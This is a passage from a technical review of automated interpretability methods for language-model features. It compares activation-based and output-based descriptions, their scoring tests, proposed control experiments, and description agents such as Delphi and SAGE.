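| MaxAct | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| Raw, MaxAct + VocabProj | 62.1 / 45.8 | 59.6 / 47.2 | 51.2 / 38.1 |
| Raw, MaxAct + TokenChange | 65.8 / 48.9 | 58.8 / 47.2 | 51.1 / 40.3 |
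| Raw, VocabProj + TokenChange | 22.6 / 50.7 | 29.2 / 44.2 | 7.1 / 40.9 |
| Raw, all three | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| Concatenated, all three | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

The clearest gains are on Gemma. For its residual-stream features, adding both kinds of output evidence to MaxAct in one prompt raised the input-based score by 10 points and the output-based score by almost 16. The output gain is larger than it looks, because a third of the answers would be correct by chance. If the judge recognises the right set in a fraction $k$ of cases and guesses in the rest, its score $s$ is

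$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{3s-1}{2}$$

Under this simple model, the judge recognised the right set from 24% of the MaxAct descriptions and 47% of the raw ensemble's. For Gemma's MLP features, the figures are 3% and 23%. The MaxAct score for those features, 35.1%, is within the margin of error of guessing, as is the MaxAct score for GPT-2's MLP features. In both cases, the MaxAct descriptions gave the judge little or no help in identifying steered text.

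Other models benefit less. The raw ensemble's output-based score is 5 points above MaxAct's for the Llama Instruct neurons, 2 to 3 points above it for Llama's MLP features and both kinds of GPT-2 feature, and slightly below it for Llama's residual-stream features. The gains in input-based score are more reliable. They range from 5 to 16 points for the six kinds of SAE feature, but the gain for the neurons is only 0.6 points.

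### Are the gains consistent?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the ensembles of all three methods were "consistently outperforming the single-methods", except for MaxAct++ on the input side. The table below shows each full ensemble's score minus the best single method's score. This comparison is demanding because the best single method often differs between inputs and outputs, but their claim implies it.

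| Kind of feature | Raw, input | Raw, output | Concatenated, input | Concatenated, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual SAE | +10.0 | +8.4 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAE | +5.3 | +8.4 | −18.8 | +9.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAE | +5.7 | −0.8 | −1.8 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE | +6.3 | −1.5 | −17.3 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | −3.6 | −4.0 | −4.9 | −1.2 |
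| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | +16.0 | +3.1 | −2.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | +10.5 | −1.2 | −15.3 | −1.1 |

The raw ensemble beats the best single method on both the input-based and output-based scores for Gemma's two kinds of feature and for GPT-2's residual-stream features. The concatenated ensemble does so only for Gemma's residual-stream features, where its gain on the input-based score is within the margin of error. For the other four kinds of feature, neither full ensemble beats the best single method on both scores. On Llama's MLP features, for example, the raw ensemble has a higher input-based score than MaxAct (62.7% against 56.4%), but its output-based score is just below TokenChange's 53.1%. The concatenated ensemble has a higher output-based score than TokenChange, at 55.5%, but its input-based score is only 39.1%.

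Many of these differences are only a point or two. The researchers report a confidence interval for each score but not for the difference between two methods. Because every method described the same features, comparing the methods feature by feature would probably have been a more sensitive test. Without that comparison, the output results on Llama and GPT-2 SAE features are close to a tie.

The claim of consistent gains is therefore fair for Gemma but too strong for the other models. Even on Gemma, the 6 to 10 point improvement that the researchers cite matches their table only if a different ensemble is used for each score, and a pipeline can use only one. The full raw ensemble would be a good choice on Gemma, where it gains 5 to 10 points over the best single method. The concatenated ensemble would be a worse choice because its input-based score on MLP features is almost 19 points below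 MaxAct's.

That drop is surprising, since the concatenated description contains the MaxAct description word for word. Part of the reason may be that Gemini had to write five activating sentences for the whole description, not five for each part, so it may often have written about the promoted tokens and ignored the MaxAct part. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest instead that longer descriptions help on the input test and concise ones on the output test.

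The researchers also overstate the difference between the single methods when they write that MaxAct does better on inputs and the output methods do better on outputs for every model and kind of feature. MaxAct does do better on inputs, often by a wide margin. On outputs, however, it beats VocabProj by almost 8 points and nearly ties with TokenChange on Llama's residual-stream features, and it scores slightly higher than both on GPT-2's. A description from activating texts can evidently identify steered text quite well, perhaps because many of these features promote words on the same topic as the words that activate them.

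### Which output evidence helps?

In practice, Neuronpedia and ByteDance combine activating texts with VocabProj, not TokenChange, so the nearest equivalent here is the two-method raw ensemble of MaxAct and VocabProj. Compared with MaxAct alone, this ensemble raised the input-based score for all seven kinds of feature, by 1 to 15 points. It changed the output-based score much less, raising it by 3 to 4 points for five kinds of feature and lowering it by 3 to 4 for the other two.

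This result is odd because the added evidence is supposed to be about outputs. It is a separate question whether the promoted tokens or something else about the ensemble improves the description of inputs. Either way, this experiment gives little reason to expect that adding only VocabProj to a pipeline will produce much better labels for steering.

TokenChange seems to combine better with MaxAct than VocabProj does. Adding TokenChange to MaxAct raised the output-based score by 13 points on Gemma's residual-stream features and by 11 on its MLP features, while adding VocabProj raised the same scores by only 3 and 4. VocabProj's list did contain useful information, since on its own it did slightly better than TokenChange on the residual-stream features. But when the explainer was given both activating texts and VocabProj tokens, its descriptions scored 52.0% on outputs, below the 56.5% from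 the VocabProj tokens alone. Apparently the descriptions often covered the texts and left out the tokens. The TokenChange list is shorter, with 40 tokens instead of 100, and may have been easier to summarise alongside five sentences.

These differences between the lists are much smaller outside Gemma. On Llama's residual-stream features, adding either one to MaxAct slightly lowered the output-based score.

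Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that output evidence can often replace activating texts, which take a lot of computation to collect. Their best example is the raw ensemble of VocabProj and TokenChange on Gemma's residual-stream features. It scored 53.1% on inputs, 3.5 points below MaxAct, and beat MaxAct by almost 14 points on outputs. The input gap was larger for every other kind of feature. On Gemma's MLP features, the ensemble scored 24.3% on inputs against 50.4% for MaxAct, and on GPT-2's it scored 7.1% against 39.7%. VocabProj and TokenChange are therefore a poor substitute for activating texts when the goal is to learn what activates an MLP feature.

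As expected, VocabProj's output-based scores improved gradually from early to late layers. All methods tended to get lower output-based scores on MLP features than on residual-stream features. The researchers suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which may make its features harder to steer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they chose clamping values to produce the same KL divergence for every feature. An MLP feature may change the probabilities just as much but spread the change over words with no common theme.

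### Human ratings

Six graduate students rated how faithfully the MaxAct, VocabProj and full raw ensemble descriptions of 100 random SAE features from Gemma-2 2B captured what activates each feature and how it affects the output. The raw ensemble scored highest on both, with MaxAct second on inputs and VocabProj second on outputs. This ranking broadly matched the automatic scores.

This is useful support because the raters did not depend on Gemini's sentences. But Gemma also had the largest and most consistent gains in the automatic evaluation, so the study cannot resolve the mixed results on Llama and GPT-2. The input ratings may also favour MaxAct, as the researchers point out, because the raters compared its descriptions with the same activating texts that the explainer had used. The raw ensemble has the same advantage.

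VocabProj did slightly worse than expected in the output ratings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this is because people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many short texts. They cite a separate study of the automatic judge, in which three graduate students did the judge's task on another 100 features, half from Gemma-2 2B and half from Llama-3.1 8B. The students read VocabProj descriptions and picked which of three sets of steered texts matched each one.

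Gur-Arieh and colleagues analysed the answers with the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining annotators. The model wins if it does at least nearly as well as the person, with an allowance made because human work costs more. The researchers set the allowance at 0.15, the value recommended for skilled annotators such as graduate students. The judge won against all three students, with a p-value of 0.03, and the researchers report that it outperformed them.

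That is a good reason to prefer the automatic judge to a few human readers for this task, but it is weaker evidence that the judge treats all the methods fairly. The students read only VocabProj descriptions, and the combined descriptions are different in form. A judge might be better or worse at handling a short phrase from MaxAct than a two-sentence account of a trigger and an effect, or three joined descriptions.

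### Features with no activating texts

VocabProj and TokenChange can describe "dead" features, which were never active on the texts in a pipeline's collection, but MaxAct cannot. The averages don't reflect this practical benefit of output evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma SAEs were dead, according to Neuronpedia's data.

The researchers tried to activate 1,850 of these features. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the feature's descriptions, and the researchers built 1,450 short sequences from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange identified. They counted a feature as revived if any of the 1,600 prompts activated it. They revived 491 residual-stream features, or 62% by their count, and 85 MLP features, or 9.1%.

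One revived feature, at layer 23 of Gemma-2 2B, has a VocabProj description about gaming, players and game mechanics. A line about player choices and branching narratives activated it. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote about game updates, game balance and a group of friends going bowling. The description seems to fit both the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on output, even though the original text collection contained no activating examples.

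Most of the revivals are less informative, because in 73% of them the successful prompt was just the start-of-text marker and one token from the lists. Gemini's sentences worked for only 12%. The lists are clearly a good place to find something that activates a dead feature, but a response to one isolated token is weak evidence of the feature's role in ordinary text. The researchers also report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens. With 1,600 attempts per feature, random tokens might have revived some features too, so it is hard to know how many revivals to credit to the output evidence.

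### Replications and newer explainers

No one appears to have independently replicated this comparison or repeated it with a newer explainer model. Later researchers have taken up the idea. For example, *automating interpretability with agents 2* cites Gur-Arieh and colleagues on features that are easier to explain by their output effects. Neither Neuronpedia nor ByteDance has published scores comparing its hybrid pipeline with a version that doesn't use output evidence.

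A stronger explainer could make combining the two sources more or less useful. GPT-4o mini seems to have made poor use of the VocabProj list when it also had activating texts, and a better model might combine them more successfully. But a better model might also infer more from the activating texts alone. For example, five passages in which "bidding" comes just before "war" may be enough to show what the feature does without a list of promoted tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the output methods and the ensembles were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and they expect better prompts to improve the scores.

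The code and descriptions are public, so another group could start by rescoring the existing descriptions with a newer judge. That would take much less work than repeating the whole experiment, and would also show whether the scores depend on which of the two judge models is used.

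## Is the gain due to the added evidence?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared whole pipelines. Their ensembles had output evidence that MaxAct lacked, but they also had a different prompt, longer answers and, for the concatenated version, three explainer calls instead of one. Any of these could have raised the scores. The published numbers are detailed enough to test some of the alternatives, and they suggest that much of the gain on inputs may come from the new prompt, while most of the gain on Gemma's outputs probably comes from the added tokens.

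### A new prompt

Most of the MaxAct descriptions came from Neuronpedia's older prompt, while the raw ensembles used a new one. The new prompt may simply produce a better description from the same five sentences. Small changes to a prompt can matter. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o mini wrote better descriptions of neurons when its prompt had one worked example instead of several, and worse ones when it was asked to reason step by step.

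Gur-Arieh and colleagues regenerated some of the MaxAct descriptions and got similar scores, but they adapted Neuronpedia's code and so used the older prompt again. Their check therefore doesn't show how well MaxAct would do with the ensemble's prompt. It is also hard to list the differences between the prompts, because Neuronpedia has apparently not documented its exact procedure in detail (*Circuit Insights*, 2025).

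If the tokens cause the improvement in describing inputs, lists that are more informative about inputs should help more. VocabProj's own input-based score roughly measures how informative its list is. The table compares that score with the points gained when the explainer also saw activating texts.

| Kind of feature | VocabProj alone, input score (%) | Gain from adding VocabProj to MaxAct | Gain from adding TokenChange to MaxAct |
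|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual SAE | 50.1 | +10.3 | +10.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAE | 20.9 | +6.2 | +6.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAE | 18.2 | +6.6 | +6.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 20.2 | +5.7 | +9.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 71.2 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | 23.7 | +15.2 | +14.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 6.3 | +11.5 | +11.4 |

There is no clear relationship between the list's own score and the gain. For six of the seven kinds of feature, the choice of list also changed the score by less than a point. GPT-2's MLP features are the clearest example. VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions each passed the input test for only about 6% of them, so the lists alone are almost no help in identifying what activates these features. Yet adding either list to MaxAct raised its score by more than 11 points. A prompt that was better regardless of the list's content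 would produce this pattern.

The tokens could still have helped, since a list that is useless alone might help an explainer choose between two plausible readings of the same sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also noticed that VocabProj and TokenChange often lead to similar descriptions, which would explain the similar gains. But it would be surprising if such weak hints added 11 points, so the prompt probably accounts for a large share of the gain on inputs.

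The prompt is a much less likely explanation for the output gains on Gemma. Two of the raw ensembles, one adding TokenChange and the other VocabProj, use the same instructions and the same five sentences, and differ only in their list of tokens. On Gemma's residual-stream features, TokenChange raised the output score by 13 points and VocabProj by only 3. Unless the VocabProj list made the descriptions worse, the new prompt can explain only about 3 of those 13 points.

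A cleaner comparison is between VocabProj alone and its ensemble with TokenChange, neither of which uses activating texts. Both use the same prompt, so the ensemble's extra tokens are the only obvious difference. Adding them raised the output-based score by 6.5 points on Gemma's residual-stream features and by 9.4 on its MLP features. For the other five kinds of feature, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.2.

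Two of the same researchers later came close to running a control for inputs. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) wanted to split neurons into simpler parts. As a baseline, they picked the SAE features that best matched each neuron's weights and described them in two ways. One set of labels came from Neuronpedia and was based on activating texts. The other came from an explainer given both activating texts and promoted tokens. They then tested whether sentences that fit a label activated the neuron more than neutral sentences did.

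Labels based on both kinds of evidence passed 1 to 5 points more often, but they did 1 to 7 points worse on a second measure, which scores how much of the neuron's range of activations the labels explain. These differences are small. The comparison is also flawed because the prompt again changed along with the evidence, and because each label was scored on a neuron instead of on the SAE feature it describes. Still, it gives no sign of a large benefit for inputs.

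### Longer descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues think description length may explain why the raw ensemble usually wins on inputs and the concatenated ensemble on outputs. They reason that a longer description is more likely to lead to a sentence with at least one activating word, while a concise one is easier to match with steered text.

The concatenated descriptions are probably longer than the raw ensemble's. The paper prints all three parts for the feature that links events such as elections and funerals to units of time. MaxAct's description, "References to political events and milestones", has 6 words. VocabProj's has 21, about days, weeks and planning, and TokenChange's has 20, about weekends and software templates. Together they have 47 words, while the model answer in the raw ensemble's prompt has 27. If length helped on inputs, the concatenated ensemble should score higher there,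 but it scores lower than the raw ensemble for all seven kinds of feature. On outputs it scores higher for six, though for one of those the difference is only 0.1 points.

A better explanation is that the output descriptions crowd out the trigger on the input test. In this example, only 6 of the 47 words are about what activates the feature. The judge in the output test needs only one part that fits and can ignore the parts that don't.

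A more serious worry is that combined descriptions may do well on outputs simply because they are longer and contain more guesses. Length may also affect the comparison between single methods. In the two examples where the paper prints both descriptions in full, VocabProj's is two to three and a half times as long as MaxAct's. Length cannot explain all the results, since MaxAct beats VocabProj on outputs for Llama's residual-stream features. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not report average lengths or compare methods at equal length. A simple first step would be to count the words in the released descriptions and compare only those of similar length.

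### More attempts at a description

Another way to improve a description is to write many and keep the best. Transluce produced the MaxAct++ descriptions this way, for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and without any output evidence. Choi and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A version of GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on earlier descriptions that had scored well, reads 10 to 20 texts that strongly activate the neuron. Double braces mark the most active tokens. It writes 25 candidate descriptions.
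2. Another model, the simulator, reads each candidate and predicts the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, on every token of 25 new texts. Twenty of these texts strongly activate the neuron and five are random.
3. The pipeline scores each candidate by the correlation between predicted and true activations, and keeps the one with the highest score.

If $s_j$ is the simulated activation at token $j$, $a_j$ is the true one, and bars mark averages over all the tokens, the simulation score is

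$$r = \frac{\sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})(a_j - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_j (a_j - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and a score near 0 means they are useless. The random texts penalise vague descriptions, which lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

Candidate descriptions of a single neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in layer 31, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. An explainer with only one attempt could have returned either. Choi and colleagues found that the best candidate's average score kept rising as they added more candidates, with the fastest gains over the first few. The highest of 25 scores could be partly due to luck, but when they rescored 100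 neurons on further texts, the average fell by only 0.04.

On the input test, MaxAct++ scored 89.8%, 4.2 points higher than ordinary MaxAct. The best raw ensemble, MaxAct with TokenChange, gained only 1.6 points. On these neurons, then, input descriptions can be improved without output evidence.

The extra attempts alone may not explain the difference. MaxAct++ also used more texts, a fine-tuned explainer and a different format, and Choi and colleagues found that marked text works better than the list of tokens and activations that the ensembles use. Simulation scoring also selects descriptions for nearly the same property that the input test measures. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had MaxAct++ descriptions only for neurons, so its advantage may not carry over to SAE features, where the ensembles gained much more on the input test.

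Despite the extra work, MaxAct++ scored only 2 points above MaxAct on outputs and almost 7 below VocabProj alone. This is unsurprising, because simulation scoring doesn't depend on how the neuron affects the model's output. The search was also fairly expensive, at about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $21,000 for the whole model. On a small budget, one explainer call with promoted tokens could still be the better choice.

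### Weaknesses of the two tests

A broad description can pass the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions just the word "stop" covers every text that activates the feature, but also many that don't. It could still pass, because a single "don't stop" in the activating sentences may be enough and the neutral sentences are unlikely to mention stopping. If promoted tokens lead the explainer to name a broader topic, the score could rise without the description becoming more accurate.

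*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses this by looking for negative sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. These are better at exposing a wrong description. A stricter threshold helps less. Avrahamy and colleagues used 40 sentences of each kind and required a statistically significant difference, but their random baseline still passed 17% to 25% of the time, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the two sets differed by chance alone.

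In the output test, the researchers prompt the judge to look for texts in which the description's "literal words" or themes occur more often. Descriptions based on promoted tokens are likely to include those words. TokenChange has a further advantage because it finds its tokens by clamping the feature, which is also how the researchers produce the test's texts. This may be fair, since anyone who plans to steer with a feature needs to know which words it will produce, but a description might score well with little more than a list of words. It would be useful to give the judge the token lists themselves instead of the explainer's descriptions. If the judge did equally well, the explainer's sentences would add nothing that this test can measure.

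The noise in the output test is a smaller problem. Random mistakes by the judge pull every method's score towards 33%, so they mostly shrink real differences. They could hardly produce a 16-point gain across about 2,000 Gemma features.

Tests can also fail to separate methods. The LessWrong post *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* compared labels based on activating examples with labels based on a very different source, NLA explanations. Both kinds of label scored about the same on three benchmarks, and close to chance, so the author suspects a fault in either the labels or the benchmarks.

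### Controls for the missing comparisons

Some fairly simple experiments could separate the effect of the added evidence from other possible causes of the gain. No one appears to have published any of them, so the ones below are proposals.

The most useful would keep the raw ensemble's prompt and activating sentences, and vary only the list of tokens. For each feature, the explainer would write one description with the real list, one with the list left blank, and one with the promoted tokens of another feature from the same layer. If $S$ is the average score in each condition, the total gain over MaxAct splits into two parts:

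$$S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{MaxAct}} = (S_{\text{blank}} - S_{\text{MaxAct}}) + (S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{blank}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new prompt and the second is the effect of the tokens. If the blank list did as well as the real one, none of the reported gain would come from the output evidence. The scores for GPT-2's MLP features suggest this could nearly be true for inputs, while the scores for Gemma suggest the real list would do much better on outputs.

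The swapped list is needed because a blank list also shortens the prompt and leaves its instructions about outputs with nothing to apply to. If swapped tokens helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from the form of the prompt, not from information about the feature. If they lowered the score below the blank condition, the explainer would be relying on the tokens even when they were wrong. That would be a concern for pipelines that use VocabProj in early layers, where its lists are least reliable. With 1,000 features per condition, the margin of error would be about 3 points, small enough to detect most of the reported gains on inputs.

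To control for length, the researchers could require about 25 words from every method. They could also ask for three different guesses from the activating texts alone. If these guesses did as well as the concatenated ensemble on outputs, the ensemble's advantage would come from having more chances to be right. If they did much worse, the promoted tokens would be adding information that the texts lack.

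A fair comparison with MaxAct++ would give both methods the same number of attempts. The same explainer would write 25 descriptions from activating texts alone and 25 from activating texts and promoted tokens, and the pipeline would keep the best of each set by simulation score. If the two winners did equally well on new texts, the tokens would only reduce the number of attempts needed to describe inputs. If the winner with tokens did better, the tokens would be helping the explainer find ideas that it rarely finds from the texts alone. Simulation scoring would tend to discard descriptions that focus on outputs, however, so to test output descriptions, the pipeline would have to choose winners by how well they identify a separate set of steered texts.

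## Does it help if the explainer can steer the model itself?

In a fixed pipeline, the explainer reads the evidence it receives and writes one answer. An agent, which is a language model with tools, can decide what to look at next. It can ask for more activating texts, amplify the feature and read what the model being studied then writes, and revise its description when the description does poorly on a test.

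The most direct evidence comes from a small study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, done in the Fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentorship programme for alignment research. Their agent could steer the model, and it scored about the same as a pipeline that reads only activating texts. But the agent rarely steered, and describing a feature's effects on output better would not have raised its score, so the result is only weak evidence against giving an explainer steering as a tool.

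### Where activation-only descriptions fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking the descriptions written by Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes Delphi's standard set-up. The explainer reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each and writes a short description. It receives no promoted tokens or steered text.

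The SPAR researchers took the first 50 features of an SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. They compared each Delphi description with one that a person had written. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit in one or two short sentences, survive edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Delphi's descriptions failed for 19 of the 50 features:

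| Problem | Features |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Apparently an output feature, but described by its inputs | 7 |
| Unclear or far too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". One of the overlong ones used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, while the researchers' own description used 14.

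Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that about 15% of features are mainly about output and that all current automated methods describe them wrongly. The 15% comes from seven features out of 50, so the true share in this SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The features also come from layer 20 of a 26-layer model. Features that promote particular tokens are common in late layers, so the share may be lower in earlier ones. The claim about all automated methods goes further than their evidence, because they tested none of the hybrid pipelines that put promoted tokens in the prompt.

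### The agent's tools

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, has roughly the tools that a person has on Neuronpedia. It can request the strongest activating texts, weaker ones from across the range, texts on which the feature is inactive, and the list of promoted tokens. From these it forms a hypothesis, which it can test in four ways:

- with sentences that should activate the feature;
- with sentences that should not;
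- with pairs of sentences that differ only in the element the hypothesis names;
- with sentences designed to break the hypothesis.

For example, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone would activate one feature. It did not, and the agent concluded that the feature concerns recorded evidence.

The steering tool can amplify or suppress the feature, and it uses KL divergence to search for a suitable strength, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Strengths of about 2 to 3 worked best, and higher ones produced gibberish. Another tool scores a draft description so the agent can revise it and try again. The agent can also save notes to reread before writing its final answer. The researchers added the notes because a run could last 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, and the agent tended to lose track of its early findings.

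Describing each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 features of this one SAE would cost about $6,000 to $28,000. Paulo and colleagues estimated that Delphi could describe a million features for $200 with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer.

The agent did fix some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns about television. For another feature, the agent dropped Delphi's long list of tokens and noticed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. Both examples come from runs the researchers aimed at Delphi's known failures, so they do not show how often the agent does better.

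### What detection and fuzzing measure

Delphi tests a description by giving it to another language model, the scorer. In detection, the scorer reads five passages at a time and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, Delphi marks some words in every passage, and the scorer decides whether the marks are correct. Some marks are on words that activate the feature, and others are on random words.

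With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, each score is the share of correct answers:

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i(z) = y_i\right]$$

Here $z$ is the description, $\hat{y}_i(z)$ is the scorer's answer for passage $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives about 50%, and Paulo and colleagues got a median of 51% on both tests when they gave features random descriptions.

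The two tests catch different mistakes. One description in the paper, for a feature of Gemma-2 9B, mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 90% on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as the right kind of word. It scored 43% on detection, because many passages contain such a verb and the description doesn't narrow down which ones activate the feature.

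In both tests, the right answers depend only on where the feature is active, so a correct statement about output can raise the score only if the scorer can infer the trigger from the effect. Suppose a feature is active on "mobile" and promotes "app". A scorer told only that the feature promotes "app" may reject a passage in which "mobile" is marked, because "mobile" is not a word for an application. In detection, it may look for passages that mention apps and miss those where the model predicted "app" but the text continued differently.

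EleutherAI had already run into this problem in 2024. One feature of Pythia, a small open model, was active on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern. It promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar tokens, and the explainer identified the feature's role once it was given them. But a scorer using the description "promotes gendered pronouns" in these tests would have to work out where Pythia is likely to predict a pronoun. EleutherAI concluded that such descriptions need a causal score.

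In the same work, giving the explainer more information, of the kind a person might use on Neuronpedia, did not significantly improve detection or fuzzing scores. The researchers thought the explainer was overthinking and getting distracted. They may be right, but better knowledge of a feature's output would often not raise these scores anyway. More generally, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls scoring by predicted activations "entirely correlational".

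Paulo and colleagues proposed a causal alternative, intervention scoring. The scorer reads text that the model wrote under steering and text that it wrote normally, and the score is how much more likely the description seems after the steered text:

$$S_{\text{int}}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

On features from layer 32 of Gemma-2 9B, with separate descriptions of effects and inputs, this score had a slightly negative correlation with the fuzzing score. Features that were harder to describe by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. One such feature promotes words about reputation but has no simple trigger, and its detection score was only 60%. A pipeline that discards features with low detection or fuzzing scores may therefore lose some whose effects are easy to explain.

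### The agent, Delphi and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of descriptions for 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote one set by hand, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. For the embedding score in the table, a small text-matching model computes how similar each passage is to a description, and the score measures how well that similarity separates activating passages from others.

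| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The agent and Delphi nearly tied. Each did best on 13 of the 27 features, and the 2-point gap between their averages could easily be chance in a sample this small. In their summary, the researchers make the human result look worse than it is by comparing the experts' detection score, 58%, with the other two methods' averages, 82% and 84%. The comparable figure for the experts is 67.6%.

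The experts' deficit comes almost entirely from detection and fuzzing, the two tests in which a language model applies the description. They are less than 2 points behind on the embedding score. Their descriptions evidently mention the right subject matter, but in a form that is hard for the language model to apply.

Feature 11 is the clearest case of a correct description of output scoring poorly. The human description, "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications", scored 55% on detection, barely better than guessing, while Delphi's description of an input pattern scored 85.5%. Delphi's description may also be correct, and the test only requires that the scorer can use it to identify which texts activate the feature. But a person who wanted to steer with this feature would learn more from the human description.

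The agent's tool for scoring drafts brought this bias into its search. A steering experiment on feature 11 might show that the feature promotes words about applications, but adding this to the description would probably lower the score. The researchers report that the agent underused steering for this reason, although they had built the steering tool specifically for output features. As they adjusted the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. On feature 7, the agent tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its answer 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without investigating further. In several other runs, it found a correct description partway through and then made it worse while refining it.

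This explanation is convincing, but the researchers did not test it by changing the score. An agent based on a small model might also neglect steering because steered text is noisy and hard to interpret. Giving the same agent an output-based score for its drafts would help separate these two explanations. Applying such a score to the existing 27 sets of descriptions could also reveal a benefit that detection and fuzzing missed. *SAEExplainer* (2026) already evaluates explanations with both an input-based and an output-based score.

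### Is there a ceiling on the scores?

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest another explanation, that many SAE features may have no clean description because they respond to several unrelated things or share a concept with other features. The agent and Delphi would then score alike because both are near the highest score these features allow. The researchers call their evidence for this weak.

Features whose activation is spread over many different tokens seem harder to describe, though the evidence comes from two groups of only five features each. When at least half of a feature's total activation fell on its single most common token, the best of the three descriptions averaged 91.6%. When that share was less than a tenth, the best averaged 76.7%.

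The human scores are poor evidence for a ceiling, though, because a ceiling would limit any description's score, and the experts scored 16 points below Delphi on the same features. On feature 1, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the human description, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. This feature allows a high score, so the problem must lie in how the scorer used the longer description. On feature 7, the human description did well when the researchers tested it by hand, but it scored about 30% on both tests, well below guessing.

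The researchers also wrote a simple script that tried several strategies for each feature and kept the description with the highest score. It beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of that gain may be luck, since the script chose descriptions by the same score used to compare the methods, but the result suggests that Delphi and the agent had not reached the highest possible score. SAE quality may well limit what any description can achieve on the most diffuse features, but it does not explain why a better description of feature 11 scored 30 points lower.

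All of these results come from one late layer of one small model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports, from informal trials, that steering works best in the middle layers, tends to cause chaotic behaviour in early ones, and has little influence in late ones. An agent might therefore find steering more informative at layer 12 than at layer 20.

### Agents that test only activations

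Several other agents use the same cycle of hypothesis and test, but mostly without output evidence. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) give GPT-5 the ten strongest activating texts from Neuronpedia and ask for four competing hypotheses. The agent writes a test sentence for each one, measures the feature's activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, without ever seeing promoted tokens or steered text.

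Han and colleagues report that their agent does much better than Neuronpedia's one-shot method when tested on sentences written from the description. The score is the share of those sentences that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known value. The agent scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and layer, in one case by 0.67 to 0.12. The gains were smaller, from zero to 0.18, when a simulator predicted activations on existing text. Han and colleagues call the first measure "causal validity", but it tests what makes the feature activate and doesn't test the feature's own effects. They sampled only ten features per layer.

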